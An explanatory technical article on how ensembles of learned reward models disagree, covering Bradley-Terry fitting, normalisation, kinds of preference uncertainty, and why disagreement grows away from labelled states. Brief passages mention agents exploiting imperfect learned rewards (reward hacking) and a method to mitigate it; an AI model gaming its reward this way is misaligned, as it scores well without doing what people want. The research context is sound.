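# Disagreement among learned reward models: what it says about uncertainty over human preferences, and why it is larger at the edges of explored state spaces

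## Learned rewards, ensembles and what their disagreement measures

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, takes an action in some state, moves to a new state and receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, to make the total reward as large as possible. In a board game the score can serve as the reward, but most of what people want from machines has no score. A common solution is to fit a reward model, a function that assigns a number to each state or action, to human judgements of the agent's behaviour. Researchers often fit several reward models, together called an ensemble, to the same judgements. When the members of the ensemble assign different numbers to the same state, the usual interpretation is that the judgements are not enough to determine what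 people prefer there. This disagreement tends to be larger in states that the agent has seldom visited and people have seldom judged, and researchers differ over what an agent should do about it.

A gridworld, a small simulated world of square cells, is enough to show how these methods work. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019) used a four-by-four gridworld in which the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. The agent earns +1 for reaching the goal cell, −1 for stepping onto a lava cell, and 0 for every other move. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or lava, or after 50 steps.

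Nobody needs to learn a reward this simple, since it takes one line to write, but the gridworld lets the experimenter check a learned reward against a known answer. Learned rewards are needed for tasks that are hard to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A hand-written reward for these tasks would have to be a function of a robot's sensor readings, and an agent that optimises a rough approximation may score well without satisfying anyone. People can't always demonstrate the task either, if the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's. But they can usually recognise a well-scrambled egg, and the method only requires them to recognise good results.

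### From two clips to a reward

The agent acts for a while, and the system cuts its recorded behaviour into short segments. A person then sees two segments side by side and picks the better one. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, each segment lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could also call the segments equally good or say that they could not compare them. The system discarded only the pairs they could not compare.

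To turn choices into numbers one needs an assumption about how choices arise. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. Write R(A) for the total reward of segment A, summed over its steps. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The probability that one segment is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their totals. A difference of 0 gives each segment an even chance, a difference of 2 gives the one with the higher total an 88% chance, and that chance approaches 100% as the difference grows. Chess ratings work the same way, with players in place of segments.

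Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to assign high probability to the choices people made. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the chosen segment, with a tie counting half for each side. Training lowers the sum of these losses over all comparisons.

Suppose segments A and B both enter the same plain cell, then A enters the goal and B enters the lava. An untrained reward model gives 0.1 to the plain cell, 0.4 to the goal and 0.2 to the lava. The totals are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so the predicted probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or 0.55. The person chooses A. The loss is −log 0.55, about 0.60, and its slope with respect to the gap between the totals is −(1 − 0.55) = −0.45. One step of gradient descent with step size 1 therefore raises the goal's reward by 0.45 to 0.85 and lowers the lava's by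 0.45 to −0.25. The totals become 0.95 and −0.15, the predicted probability rises to 0.75, and the loss falls to 0.29.

The estimated reward of the plain cell has not changed, because the cell occurs in both segments, so its reward cancels and the answer gives no information about it. In a model that, unlike a neural network, stores a separate number for every cell, the other thirteen cells also keep whatever values the starting weights gave them.

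If 88 out of 100 answers favour the goal, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 2, but if all 100 do, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows. Something else, usually a penalty on large parameters, then has to limit the gap. People also make mistakes at a fairly constant rate, even on obvious pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% and keeps one careless answer from shrinking the fitted gap very much.

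### Several models from one set of answers

Two reward models with the same architecture, data and random choices would be identical, so their agreement would be uninformative. Designers therefore have to make the members of an ensemble differ. The easiest way is to give each member different random starting weights. Another is to feed each member the comparisons in a different order or in different small batches. Clarke did both with five networks, and Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did both with three. Christiano and colleagues instead varied the data. Each member learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the original set, so some comparisons occurred more than once and roughly a third did not occur. For language models, where a full copy per member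 takes a lot of computing resources, designers often put several small networks on top of one shared model. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models, adds a penalty to this setup that keeps each small network near its own starting weights, so that training does not erase the differences.

With K members, where r₁(s), …, r_K(s) are their rewards for state s, the ensemble's estimate is the mean

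m(s) = (r₁(s) + … + r_K(s)) / K,

and the disagreement is the standard deviation

u(s) = √( ((r₁(s) − m(s))² + … + (r_K(s) − m(s))²) / (K − 1) ),

or its square, the variance. Say that five members give the goal cell 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.07. For a far corner that no labelled clip has included they give −0.6, 0.1, 0.9, −0.2 and 0.8. The mean is a harmless-looking 0.2, and the standard deviation is 0.64.

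### Putting the members on one scale

These figures are meaningful only if the members' rewards share the same zero point, and the loss does not enforce this. Adding a constant c to the reward of every cell raises the total for every k-step segment by kc, so the difference between two such segments stays the same. Two members can therefore differ by 10 in every cell and still have the same loss.

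| Cell | Member 1 | Member 2 | Standard deviation, raw | Standard deviation, each member centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 11 | 7.07 | 0 |
| Plain | 0 | 10 | 7.07 | 0 |
| Lava | −1 | 9 | 7.07 | 0 |

The two members predict the same probability for every pair of equally long segments, so they agree on every comparison a person could be asked to make. Their raw standard deviation is still very large. Subtracting each member's average over the three cells from its rewards removes this spread. *RewardUQ* describes this kind of centring as crucial and often overlooked.

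The problem is worse in language models because people compare two responses to the same prompt and never responses to different prompts, so each model can add a different arbitrary constant to its rewards for every prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that taking the median or the minimum across members is then meaningless. They fix this by adding to the loss a small multiple of the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls every pair towards balancing around zero. Christiano and colleagues normalised each member separately before averaging. Liang and colleagues restricted all outputs to the range from −1 to 1, which limits the size of the constant but does not remove it.

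Adding a constant c to every step's reward leaves the comparison unchanged only because the two segments are equally long. If one segment had two steps and the other three, the longer would gain an extra c, and the choice would depend on c. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved more generally, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons between fragments of every length determine the reward of every possible move exactly. Comparisons between whole episodes alone leave more freedom, because reward can shift from one step to another without changing how the episodes compare. Ensemble members could then disagree about individual cells while agreeing on every comparison people had been asked to make.

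Ensemble members can also differ only in scale. A member with rewards 1, 0 and −1 ranks every pair of segments the same way as one with rewards 3, 0 and −3. If the person answers without error, as Clarke's simulated annotator did, no answer can distinguish the two, and dividing each member's rewards by their spread is a sensible correction. If the person's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, the first member gives an 88% chance that the person prefers the goal to the lava, and the second gives 99.8%. Noisy answers are more informative here, as Skalse and colleagues observe, because the error rate reveals how much better one segment is. In that case, rescaling discards a real disagreement about the strength of the preference.

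Centring also requires a choice of states to average over, and that choice affects where disagreement appears. In the extreme case, subtracting each member's reward for the starting cell from all of its rewards makes disagreement at that cell exactly zero, regardless of how much is known about the cell. Centring on the labelled states has a similar but milder effect. A map that shows low disagreement in the middle and high disagreement at the edges is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the members were normalised.

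### Three things that go by the name of uncertainty

"Uncertainty about preferences" can mean at least three things. One is a lack of knowledge, which machine-learning papers call epistemic uncertainty. For example, nobody has asked people what they prefer in the far corner, and a few answers would settle it.

Another is noise in one person's answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past queries and judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, a pattern Bradley-Terry predicts. If we ignore ties and treat all pairs alike, someone who chooses a given side 80% of the time would repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²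 = 0.68), which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4. Removing careless annotators would probably not fix this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistent individual annotators were in a dataset of judgements about harm and found a continuous range, with no separate cluster of bad ones.

Annotators can also disagree because their preferences differ. Suppose that one route to the goal is short but skirts the lava, and the other is long and safe. Half of the annotators always prefer the short route and half always prefer the long one, and none of them is confused or has made a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for mistakes and unclear instructions, and treats disagreement that stems from people's beliefs and experiences as signal worth recording. A single reward model cannot record it. *Distributional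 Preference Learning* (2023) proved that standard preference learning implicitly combines such annotators' preferences using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

Noise and differences between people look the same in ordinary data. A 50–50 split on the two routes might come from annotators who are each tossing a coin or from two firm camps. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that no number of anonymous one-off choices can distinguish these cases, but asking the same person twice can. Answers from two different people differ half the time in both cases. Two answers from the same person also differ half the time if annotators are tossing coins, but never if they are in firm camps. The gap between the two rates isolates the lasting differences between people. Annotators may also have had no preference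 but had to choose, which can only be detected by giving them an option to abstain.

Disagreement between members mainly reflects lack of knowledge. If every member predicts a probability of 0.5 that a person will choose the short route, the members agree perfectly, even though the answer is as unpredictable as possible, with a variance of 0.25. If half of the members instead predict 0 and the other half 1, the average is still 0.5 and the total variance still 0.25, but all of that variance is now between the members. *RewardUQ* shows that, in general, total variance equals the variance of the members' predictions plus the average variance that each member predicts for the answer. *AERO* (2026), a method for choosing which comparisons to send for labelling, makes the same split with entropy instead of variance.

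As answers about the two routes accumulate, every member should settle near 0.5, whether people are choosing at random or are split into two camps. Low disagreement among the members therefore shows, at best, that more answers of the same kind would not change the fitted reward, not that people agree. When labels are few, noise in the answers also adds to disagreement. With ten random answers, one member's resampled data may favour the short route seven to three and another's the long route six to four, so the two will disagree by chance. For this sort of reason, *UBP2* (2026), a robot-learning method, treats plain disagreement as a mixture of noise and lack of knowledge, and uses a different measure for its reward models that is meant to isolate lack of knowledge.

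### Which edge

The claim that disagreement is larger at the edges also needs unpacking, because "edge" has three meanings that a gridworld makes easy to confuse.

Wall cells are those at the physical boundary of the grid, which in a four-by-four grid means twelve of the sixteen cells. In Clarke's simplest layout, the agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the bottom left, so the shortest route runs along a wall. Once the agent has learned the task, it visits wall cells most, so there is no reason to expect the reward models to disagree much on them.

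The frontier is the outer part of the region that the agent has visited, where visits and labels are few. It may lie in the middle of the grid, but it coincides with the walls if the agent starts at the centre and wanders outwards, which is perhaps why people treat the two as the same. Visits matter because a person can judge only behaviour that has occurred. Clarke notes that if the untrained reward model happens to give some region a low reward, the agent stays away, so nobody ever sees a clip from that region and the low reward is never corrected. A visit doesn't guarantee a label, however, because an agent may cross a cell a thousand times without anyone judging a clip that contains it.

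In the broadest sense, the edge includes any input unlike the labelled data, even where there is no grid or map. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task that differed only in their random seeds. On familiar held-out summaries, the largest models they used in ensembles averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation across models of 0.8 points. Their rankings of new summaries diverged as reinforcement learning moved the language model away from the text people had judged. The edge in this sense depends on distance from the data, and how to measure that distance for a neural network is an open problem.

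There are four views on what to do when the members of an ensemble disagree. Christiano and colleagues (2017) asked people about the behaviour on which the members disagreed, and *AERO* now does the same for language models. Liang and colleagues propose sending the agent to states where the members disagree by giving it extra reward for visiting them. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, keeps the agent away from such states by shrinking the reward wherever an ensemble's value estimates diverge or simulated annotators give scattered scores. The fourth view is that disagreement is a signal to distrust. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues that an ensemble cancels its members' independent errors but leaves their shared mistakes untouched.

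## Why disagreement grows away from the labelled states

How an agent should respond to disagreement depends partly on where the disagreement appears, which one can work out by hand in simple enough models. Suppose a researcher repeated a labelling exercise many times, showing people the same pairs of segments but collecting fresh answers, and fitted one reward model each time. The estimated reward of a given cell would differ a little between repetitions. The variance of these estimates is the sampling variance.

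Repeating the labelling many times is impractical, but an ensemble can approximate it. Christiano and colleagues trained each member on a resampled set of comparisons, which stands in for a fresh set of answers. If the approximation is good, the squared disagreement estimates the sampling variance, so whatever raises that variance in cells far from the labelled states should also raise disagreement there. Neural networks differ from the simple models in several ways, but the simple models show where the effect comes from and roughly how large it should be.

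### Counting labels

Suppose people rate single cells instead of comparing segments, the model stores one number per cell, and each rating equals the cell's true reward plus independent noise with variance σ². The natural estimate of a cell's reward is the average of its n ratings. This estimate has variance σ²/n, so four times as many ratings halve its standard deviation.

Resampling reproduces this well when n is ten or more and badly when n is one. If a cell has a single rating, every member whose sample includes it learns the same value, and the others keep their starting values. In an ensemble of three, all three samples include the rating about a quarter of the time, and the members then agree perfectly even though they learned from only one rating.

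The 1/n rule produces an edge effect because states farther from the start get fewer visits. For example, an agent might start in one cell of a long corridor and step left or right at random, four steps per episode, for 160 episodes. People label one visit in ten.

| Distance from start | Average visits per cell | Labels per cell | Variance of the estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30 | 0.03σ² |
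| 1 | 140 | 14 | 0.07σ² |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 0.13σ² |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 0.50σ² |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 1.00σ² |

The variance four cells from the start is thirty times the variance at the start. Walls don't cause this increase, because the agent never gets near one.

Longer episodes in a larger world show the same pattern. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, let several agents explore a chain of 31 states from the middle, in episodes of 20 steps. The agent that moved at random failed to reach the ends, since a 20-step random walk reaches a given end only about once in 2,500 episodes. A second agent could see the reward, which was at the right-hand end, and it concentrated its visits on that side. In a 21-by-21 gridworld, it likewise concentrated its visits around the one rewarding cell.

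An agent trained on a learned reward should behave like the second agent, except that it heads for whatever the current reward model rates highly. Its labels then cluster along a few routes, and the frontier can begin one cell to the side of them. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran an agent that sought out the states it had visited least, and it covered the whole chain. The low visit counts at the ends were therefore due to how the other agents moved, not to the shape of the chain.

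### Comparisons along a corridor

People usually compare segments, and the rewards of the cells that two segments share cancel. If the segments differ only at the last step, where one enters cell i and the other enters its neighbour j, the answer gives information only about the difference in reward between i and j. The whole dataset forms a graph, with a node for each cell and a link between any two cells that people have compared.

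How much does one link reveal? Let p be the true probability that a person prefers i, and F the fraction of n answers that favour i. The variance of F is p(1 − p)/n. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the estimated gap is log(F/(1 − F)), and near p a small change in F changes this estimate by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the variance of F by the square of that factor gives

variance of the estimated gap ≈ 1 / (n p(1 − p)).

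Statisticians call p(1 − p) the information in one answer. At a tie it is 1/4, its largest value, so the variance is 4/n. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, use the same expansion and write the factor 1/(p(1 − p)) as ρ + 2 + 1/ρ, where ρ is the odds of preferring i. For a reward gap of 2, which gives 88% agreement, the variance is 9.5/n, and for a gap of 4 it is 57/n. A strong preference is therefore easy to detect, but the size of the reward gap is hard to estimate. This means a goal cell that everyone prefers by a wide margin can have an uncertain reward even though the agent visits it constantly.

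The approximation needs a reasonable number of answers. If a question is really a tie, five answers have a 1 in 16 chance of all agreeing, which makes the estimated gap infinite. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, restate a 1957 result that a unique finite estimate exists if and only if, for every way of dividing the cells into two groups, each group has a cell that was preferred at least once to a cell in the other.

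Now take a corridor of five cells whose true rewards are equal, with 40, 20, 10 and 5 answers on the four links between neighbouring cells. The estimated reward of the fifth cell relative to the first is the sum of the four estimated gaps. Each gap is estimated from separate answers, so the variances add.

| Cell | Answers on the link from the previous cell | Variance of that link | Variance relative to cell 1 | Variance with rewards centred on zero |
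|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 0 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.69 |

The last link is eight times as uncertain as the first, but the last cell is fifteen times as uncertain as the second, because its error combines the errors of every link between it and cell 1. If the same 75 answers were spread evenly, the variances relative to cell 1 would still rise with distance, from 0.21 to 0.43, 0.64 and 0.85.

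The right-hand column comes from subtracting the average of all five rewards, as one would before measuring disagreement in an ensemble. Cell 1 now looks less certain than cell 3, even though the best-labelled link in the corridor ends at cell 1. This happens because the average includes the poorly known fifth cell, whose error then enters every other cell's centred reward. The fifth cell is the least certain under either convention, but the ranking of the other four depends on the choice of zero point, which has nothing to do with the data. The gap between cells 1 and 5 has variance 1.5 whichever zero point one picks. This is one reason *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) recommends measuring errors on pairs of items.

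If nobody has compared any cell on one side of the corridor with any cell on the other, the variance of the gap between the two sides is infinite. Shavit (2026) proves a similar result in *Comparing Measurements of Pictorial Depth* for experiments on how deep a picture looks, where sets of scores with no chain of valid links between them stay on unrelated scales. The members of an ensemble would still assign numbers to both sides, but the gap between the sides would come from starting weights and penalties.

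### A grid with equal labels everywhere

A corridor has only one route between two cells, but a grid has many, and each provides some evidence about the gap. The variance of the estimated gap can be calculated by treating the grid as an electrical circuit. If each link is replaced by a resistor whose resistance equals the link's variance, the variance of the estimated gap between two cells is their effective resistance, which is the resistance one would measure between them with the whole circuit in place. Resistances in series add, as the variances did in the corridor. For resistors in parallel, the reciprocals of the resistances add, so an extra route can lower the variance but never raise it.

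In *Error Scaling Laws for Linear Optimal Estimation from Relative Measurements*, Barooah and Hespanha (2009) use this equivalence for sensors that estimate their positions from noisy measurements of the distance and direction to their neighbours. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, Hendrickx and colleagues proved that the relative error scales with the square root of the resistance when there are many answers per link, and that no other method can do much better.

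We can compute every variance at once from the graph Laplacian, L, a matrix built from the links. Each diagonal entry is the total information on the links that meet at a cell, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the information on the link between two cells. A link with n answers carries information n p(1 − p), or about n/4 near a tie. Adding a constant to every reward leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so L has no inverse, but its pseudoinverse, L⁺, inverts L for rewards that sum to zero. The diagonal of L⁺ holds the variances of the centred rewards, and the effective resistance between cells i and j is L⁺ᵢᵢ + L⁺ⱼⱼ − 2L⁺ᵢⱼ.

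Consider a three-by-three grid in which all cells are equally good and people have given n answers on each of the twelve neighbouring pairs. No region has been neglected. The variance of each centred reward is 4/n times the number in the cell:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.542 | 0.361 | 0.542 |
| Middle | 0.361 | 0.222 | 0.361 |
| Bottom | 0.542 | 0.361 | 0.542 |

The standard deviation in a corner is 1.56 times that in the centre. Splitting the possible errors into patterns shows why. A row of three cells has three basic patterns: a constant (1, 1, 1), a tilt (1, 0, −1) and a bend (1, −2, 1). For a single row, the Laplacian multiplies these by 0, 1 and 3. Each pattern on the grid combines one pattern across with one down, and its multiplier is the sum of their multipliers. Once each grid pattern is scaled so that its squared entries sum to 1, its contribution to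 a cell's variance is its squared entry at that cell divided by its multiplier. The variance is the sum of these contributions over all patterns except the constant one.

A small multiplier means that the comparisons barely constrain the pattern. The two least constrained patterns are the left-to-right and top-to-bottom tilts, each with multiplier 1. A tilt changes each gap between neighbours only slightly, so the answers can easily fail to reveal it, but it raises some outer cells and lowers others while leaving the centre unchanged. Together, the two tilts contribute 0.333 of the 0.542 in each corner and nothing in the centre. Only three patterns contribute to the centre, 2/27 each, for a total of 0.222.

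The extra routes lower the resistance a good deal, even in a grid this small. The shortest route between opposite corners has four links, so on its own it would have a resistance of 4 (in units of 4/n). In the full grid, the current spreads over two links, then four, then four again, then two, so the resistance is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1.5.

Centring distorted the results for the corridor, but it doesn't create the pattern here. The resistance between a corner and its neighbour is 0.71, against 0.58 between the centre and its neighbour, and neither figure depends on a zero point. If opposite edges of the grid were joined, so that an agent leaving on the right came back on the left, all nine cells would have the same variance, 0.222.

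Corners are uncertain partly because they have two links where the centre has four. No rearrangement of answers among neighbouring pairs could give all nine cells equal counts, because on a grid coloured like a chessboard, every such comparison involves one of the five dark cells and one of the four light ones. The light cells must therefore have more answers on average. In large graphs, though, the number of links per cell is a poor guide to uncertainty. Barooah and Hespanha compare three infinite networks in which every node has exactly six links: a line with links to the three nearest nodes on each side, a flat triangular lattice and a cubic lattice. The variance grows in proportion to distance in the line and with the logarithm of distance in the triangular lattice, but it stays below a fixed limit in the cubic lattice.

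An ordinary gridworld is two-dimensional, so distance has only a weak effect when all areas are equally labelled. In an unbounded square grid, the variance of the gap between two cells is 0.5 times 4/n for neighbours, about 1.25 times at ten cells apart and about 1.98 times at a hundred. In a corridor, the multiples are 1, 10 and 100. Most of the disagreement at the frontier of an open grid must therefore come from labels becoming sparser. The layout adds much more disagreement in a maze, or in two well-labelled rooms joined by a door that people have rarely judged. The variance of any gap between the rooms includes the door's variance, which is 0.8 with five answers, however thoroughly people have labelled the rooms.

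Disagreement also grows less with distance when comparisons reach beyond neighbouring cells. Chen studied grids in which people can compare items up to r steps apart. Ignoring constants, far-apart items in a line of N become nearly as easy to compare as nearby ones once r reaches the square root of N, which is about ten cells in a corridor of 100. In a square grid, r needs to grow only with the square root of the logarithm of N.

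Han and colleagues bound the error with two terms, a resistance term for the particular pair and a term that depends on how well connected the whole graph is. They show that the resistance gives the correct variance when the first term is clearly larger. In a corridor with the same number of answers on each link, the second term grows faster than the square of the length. The resistance formula is therefore a guide for long, thinly labelled corridors, where the predicted disagreement is greatest, but the bound does not guarantee it there.

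### States that share features

If every cell has its own number, labels in one cell don't affect the prediction for the next unless someone compares the two. This is unrealistic, because real reward models compute the reward from features of the state, such as position or colour, so labels in one place affect predictions elsewhere.

The simplest case is a straight line. Let the reward be a + bx, where x is a cell's position, and let people rate n cells with independent noise of variance σ². The variance of the fitted reward at x is

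σ² × (1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx),

where x̄ is the average position of the ratings and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from x̄. The 1/n is the uncertainty about the overall level. The other term is the uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further x lies from the middle of the data, because the fitted line pivots there.

With one rating at each of positions 1 to 5, x̄ is 3 and Sxx is 10. The variance is 0.2σ² at position 3, 0.6σ² at position 5, 2.7σ² at position 8 and 5.1σ² at position 10. Position 5 has three times the variance of position 3, even though each has one rating. Beyond the data, the variance grows without limit, with the square of the distance from x̄. If people compare states instead of rating them, the intercept a cancels, and the variance of the gap in predicted reward between two states is the squared difference of their positions times the variance of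 b.

Unlimited growth follows from assuming that the same line holds everywhere. A Gaussian process makes a weaker assumption. It treats the rewards of all states as jointly Gaussian, with a covariance k that shrinks as two states become less alike. Before any labels, each state has a prior variance k(x, x). After labels on a set A of states, the variance at x is

k(x, x) − k(x, A) [K_A + σ²I]⁻¹ k(A, x),

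where K_A holds the covariances among the labelled states. The subtracted part is what the labels explain. For states far from every label the covariances in k(x, A) are close to zero, the labels explain nothing, and the variance returns to its prior value.

Suppose the Gaussian process has a prior variance of 1, a covariance of exp(−d²/8) between states d cells apart, and a single label with noise variance 0.1. Its posterior variance is then 0.09 at the labelled cell, 0.29 one cell away, 0.67 at two, 0.98 at four and practically 1 at eight. Uncertainty rises away from the data in both models, but a state twenty cells away is much more uncertain than one ten cells away under the straight line, while the two are practically equally uncertain under the Gaussian process.

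The variance of a Gaussian process depends only on where the labels are, not on their values. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, point out that one can therefore plan a whole set of measurements in advance. (With Bradley-Terry comparisons this holds only approximately, since p(1 − p) depends on the rewards.) They studied where to put thermometers and rain gauges, and found an edge effect that matters when collecting labels where uncertainty is highest.

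A common rule in that field places each new sensor wherever the variance is currently largest. This favours locations as far apart as possible, which in a bounded area lie along the border. Krause and colleagues object that a sensor on the border "wastes" information, because part of the region it could have informed lies outside the area of interest. Consider a corridor of five cells with the covariance and noise above. The two end cells are the pair for which labelling one reduces uncertainty about the other least. Labelling both ends leaves an average variance of 0.22 over the five cells and 0.40 in the middle cell. Labelling the second and fourth cells instead leaves an average of 0.16 and a maximum of 0.26.

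Krause and colleagues favour mutual information, a criterion Caselton and Zidek proposed in 1984, which chooses the locations whose measurements most reduce uncertainty about the unmeasured ones. They devised an efficient approximation and compared it with the variance rule on temperatures from 46 sensors in a laboratory and on decades of rainfall records from 167 regions of Washington and Oregon. Mutual information placed sensors more centrally and predicted the held-out readings better in almost every test. On the rainfall data, the variance rule often needed several more sensors to predict equally well. High uncertainty at a border is real, but it is a poor measure of how much a label there would reduce uncertainty elsewhere.

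### Walls, frontiers and exceptions

In these derivations, being next to a wall doesn't by itself make a cell uncertain. The counts depend on how the agent moves, and small details of the simulator can change them. Suppose an agent picks one of four directions at random and stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. In the long run it visits every cell equally often, which in a four-by-four grid like Clarke's, ignoring the goal and the lava, is 6.25% of the time for each cell. If the agent picks at random among legal moves only, each cell's long-run share of visits is proportional to its number of neighbours, so a corner gets 4.2%, any other wall cell 6.25% and an inner cell 8.3%. If labels are proportional to visits and the model learns a separate number for each cell, corners have twice the variance of inner cells under the second rule and the same variance under the first.

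In the long run, each kind of agent crosses all links equally often. If people compare neighbouring states in proportion to how often the agent steps between them, the calculation for equal numbers of answers on every neighbouring pair applies to both kinds. The reward estimates are then less certain at the corners, even when the agent visits every state equally often.

The starting cell affects where a random agent ends up for longer in a larger grid. For the agent that stays put at walls, this influence shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every six steps in a four-by-four grid, but only about every 180 steps in a 21-by-21 grid. Clarke's episodes could last up to 50 steps, which is long enough for the influence to become negligible in the smaller grid if the agent avoids the goal and the lava that long. In the larger grid, 50-step episodes would leave a clear frontier around the start.

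It is also easy to construct cases where the centre is more uncertain than the edges. In a three-by-three grid, an agent might patrol only the eight outer cells, with people giving 40 answers on each link between adjacent cells in that ring, but only five comparing the centre with a single neighbour. The gap between opposite corners then has a variance of 0.2, because two routes of four links each connect them. The gap between the centre and a corner next to that neighbour has a variance of 0.89. In Krause and colleagues' laboratory, two areas near the middle of the floor had no sensors, and the model's variance was higher there than around the sensors.

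When states share features, the edge of what the labels cover can be somewhere unexpected, even next to the start. Suppose the reward depends only on the colour of the floor, and people have rated grey cells a hundred times. The reward estimate for a grey cell in the far corner then has a variance of σ²/100, although the agent has never been there. If the only red cell in the grid is next to the start and nobody has rated it, there are no labels from which to estimate its reward.

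## How neural networks come to disagree, and when they fail to

A neural network is neither a straight line nor a Gaussian process, but a very wide one behaves a lot like the latter. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from a formula for the output of such a network after it has trained on ratings with a squared-error loss:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)).

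Here f₀ is the function the network computes with its random starting weights, X is the set of labelled states and Y is their ratings. Θ, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on one state changes the output at another. Training adds a correction to f₀ that makes the output match the ratings exactly at the labelled states. The correction is close to zero at states that Θ links only weakly to the labelled ones, so the output there stays close to its starting value.

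Suppose one cell has a rating of 1.0, and Θ falls with distance d as exp(−d²/8). Two members with different starting weights then train as follows.

| Distance from the labelled cell | Member 1, before and after | Member 2, before and after | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 → 1.00 | 0.5 → 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.1 → 0.75 | 0.3 → 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.7 → 0.70 | −0.5 → −0.50 | 1.20 |

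The gap of 1.20 in the distant cell is left over from the random starting weights and does not reflect anyone's preferences. It is informative only because labels near that cell would have removed it. Training on comparisons makes the formula more complicated, but each step still changes the predicted reward in an unlabelled cell only to the extent that Θ links that cell to labelled ones.

In real networks Θ doesn't fall off so neatly. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that plain networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, become linear along any direction from the origin, often soon after the data end. If the slopes differ between members, disagreement keeps growing with distance. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent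 Kernel*, trained 300 small networks on a star-shaped set of points and split their variance by source. The part due to the starting functions grew with distance from the data. Another part, due to random differences in Θ between members, depended on the angle to the data. This second part is inversely proportional to network width, so in wide networks most of the disagreement comes from the starting functions.

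### Starting weights, resampled data and prior functions

Different starting weights are the easiest source of diversity in an ensemble, but they can fail completely. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, point out that they produce no diversity in linear regression, because the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it from any start. The same is true of a gridworld model that stores one number per cell, if its loss includes a penalty on large rewards. Every member ends up with the same table, so the members agree perfectly even on cells that no comparison has involved, which the penalty pulls to zero.

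*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained an ensemble of final layers, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total, on top of one shared language model. Identically trained members disagreed about the same responses. The paper attributes this to real variance in the learned preferences. But if each final layer is a linear function of fixed features, its loss is convex as well, and some of the disagreement may depend only on when training stopped.

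Resampling the comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did, makes ensemble members differ where the labels are noisy or few, but it can't create differences that no subset of the data contains. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) note that if an agent has only ever received zero reward, a resampled ensemble "may simply learn to predict zero for all states".

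One way to preserve disagreement is to give each ensemble member a second network, called a prior function, whose random weights never change. The member's output is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and training adjusts only the first network to make the sum fit the data. Near the data, the trained network compensates for the fixed one. Farther away, training doesn't force it to compensate, so the members still disagree.

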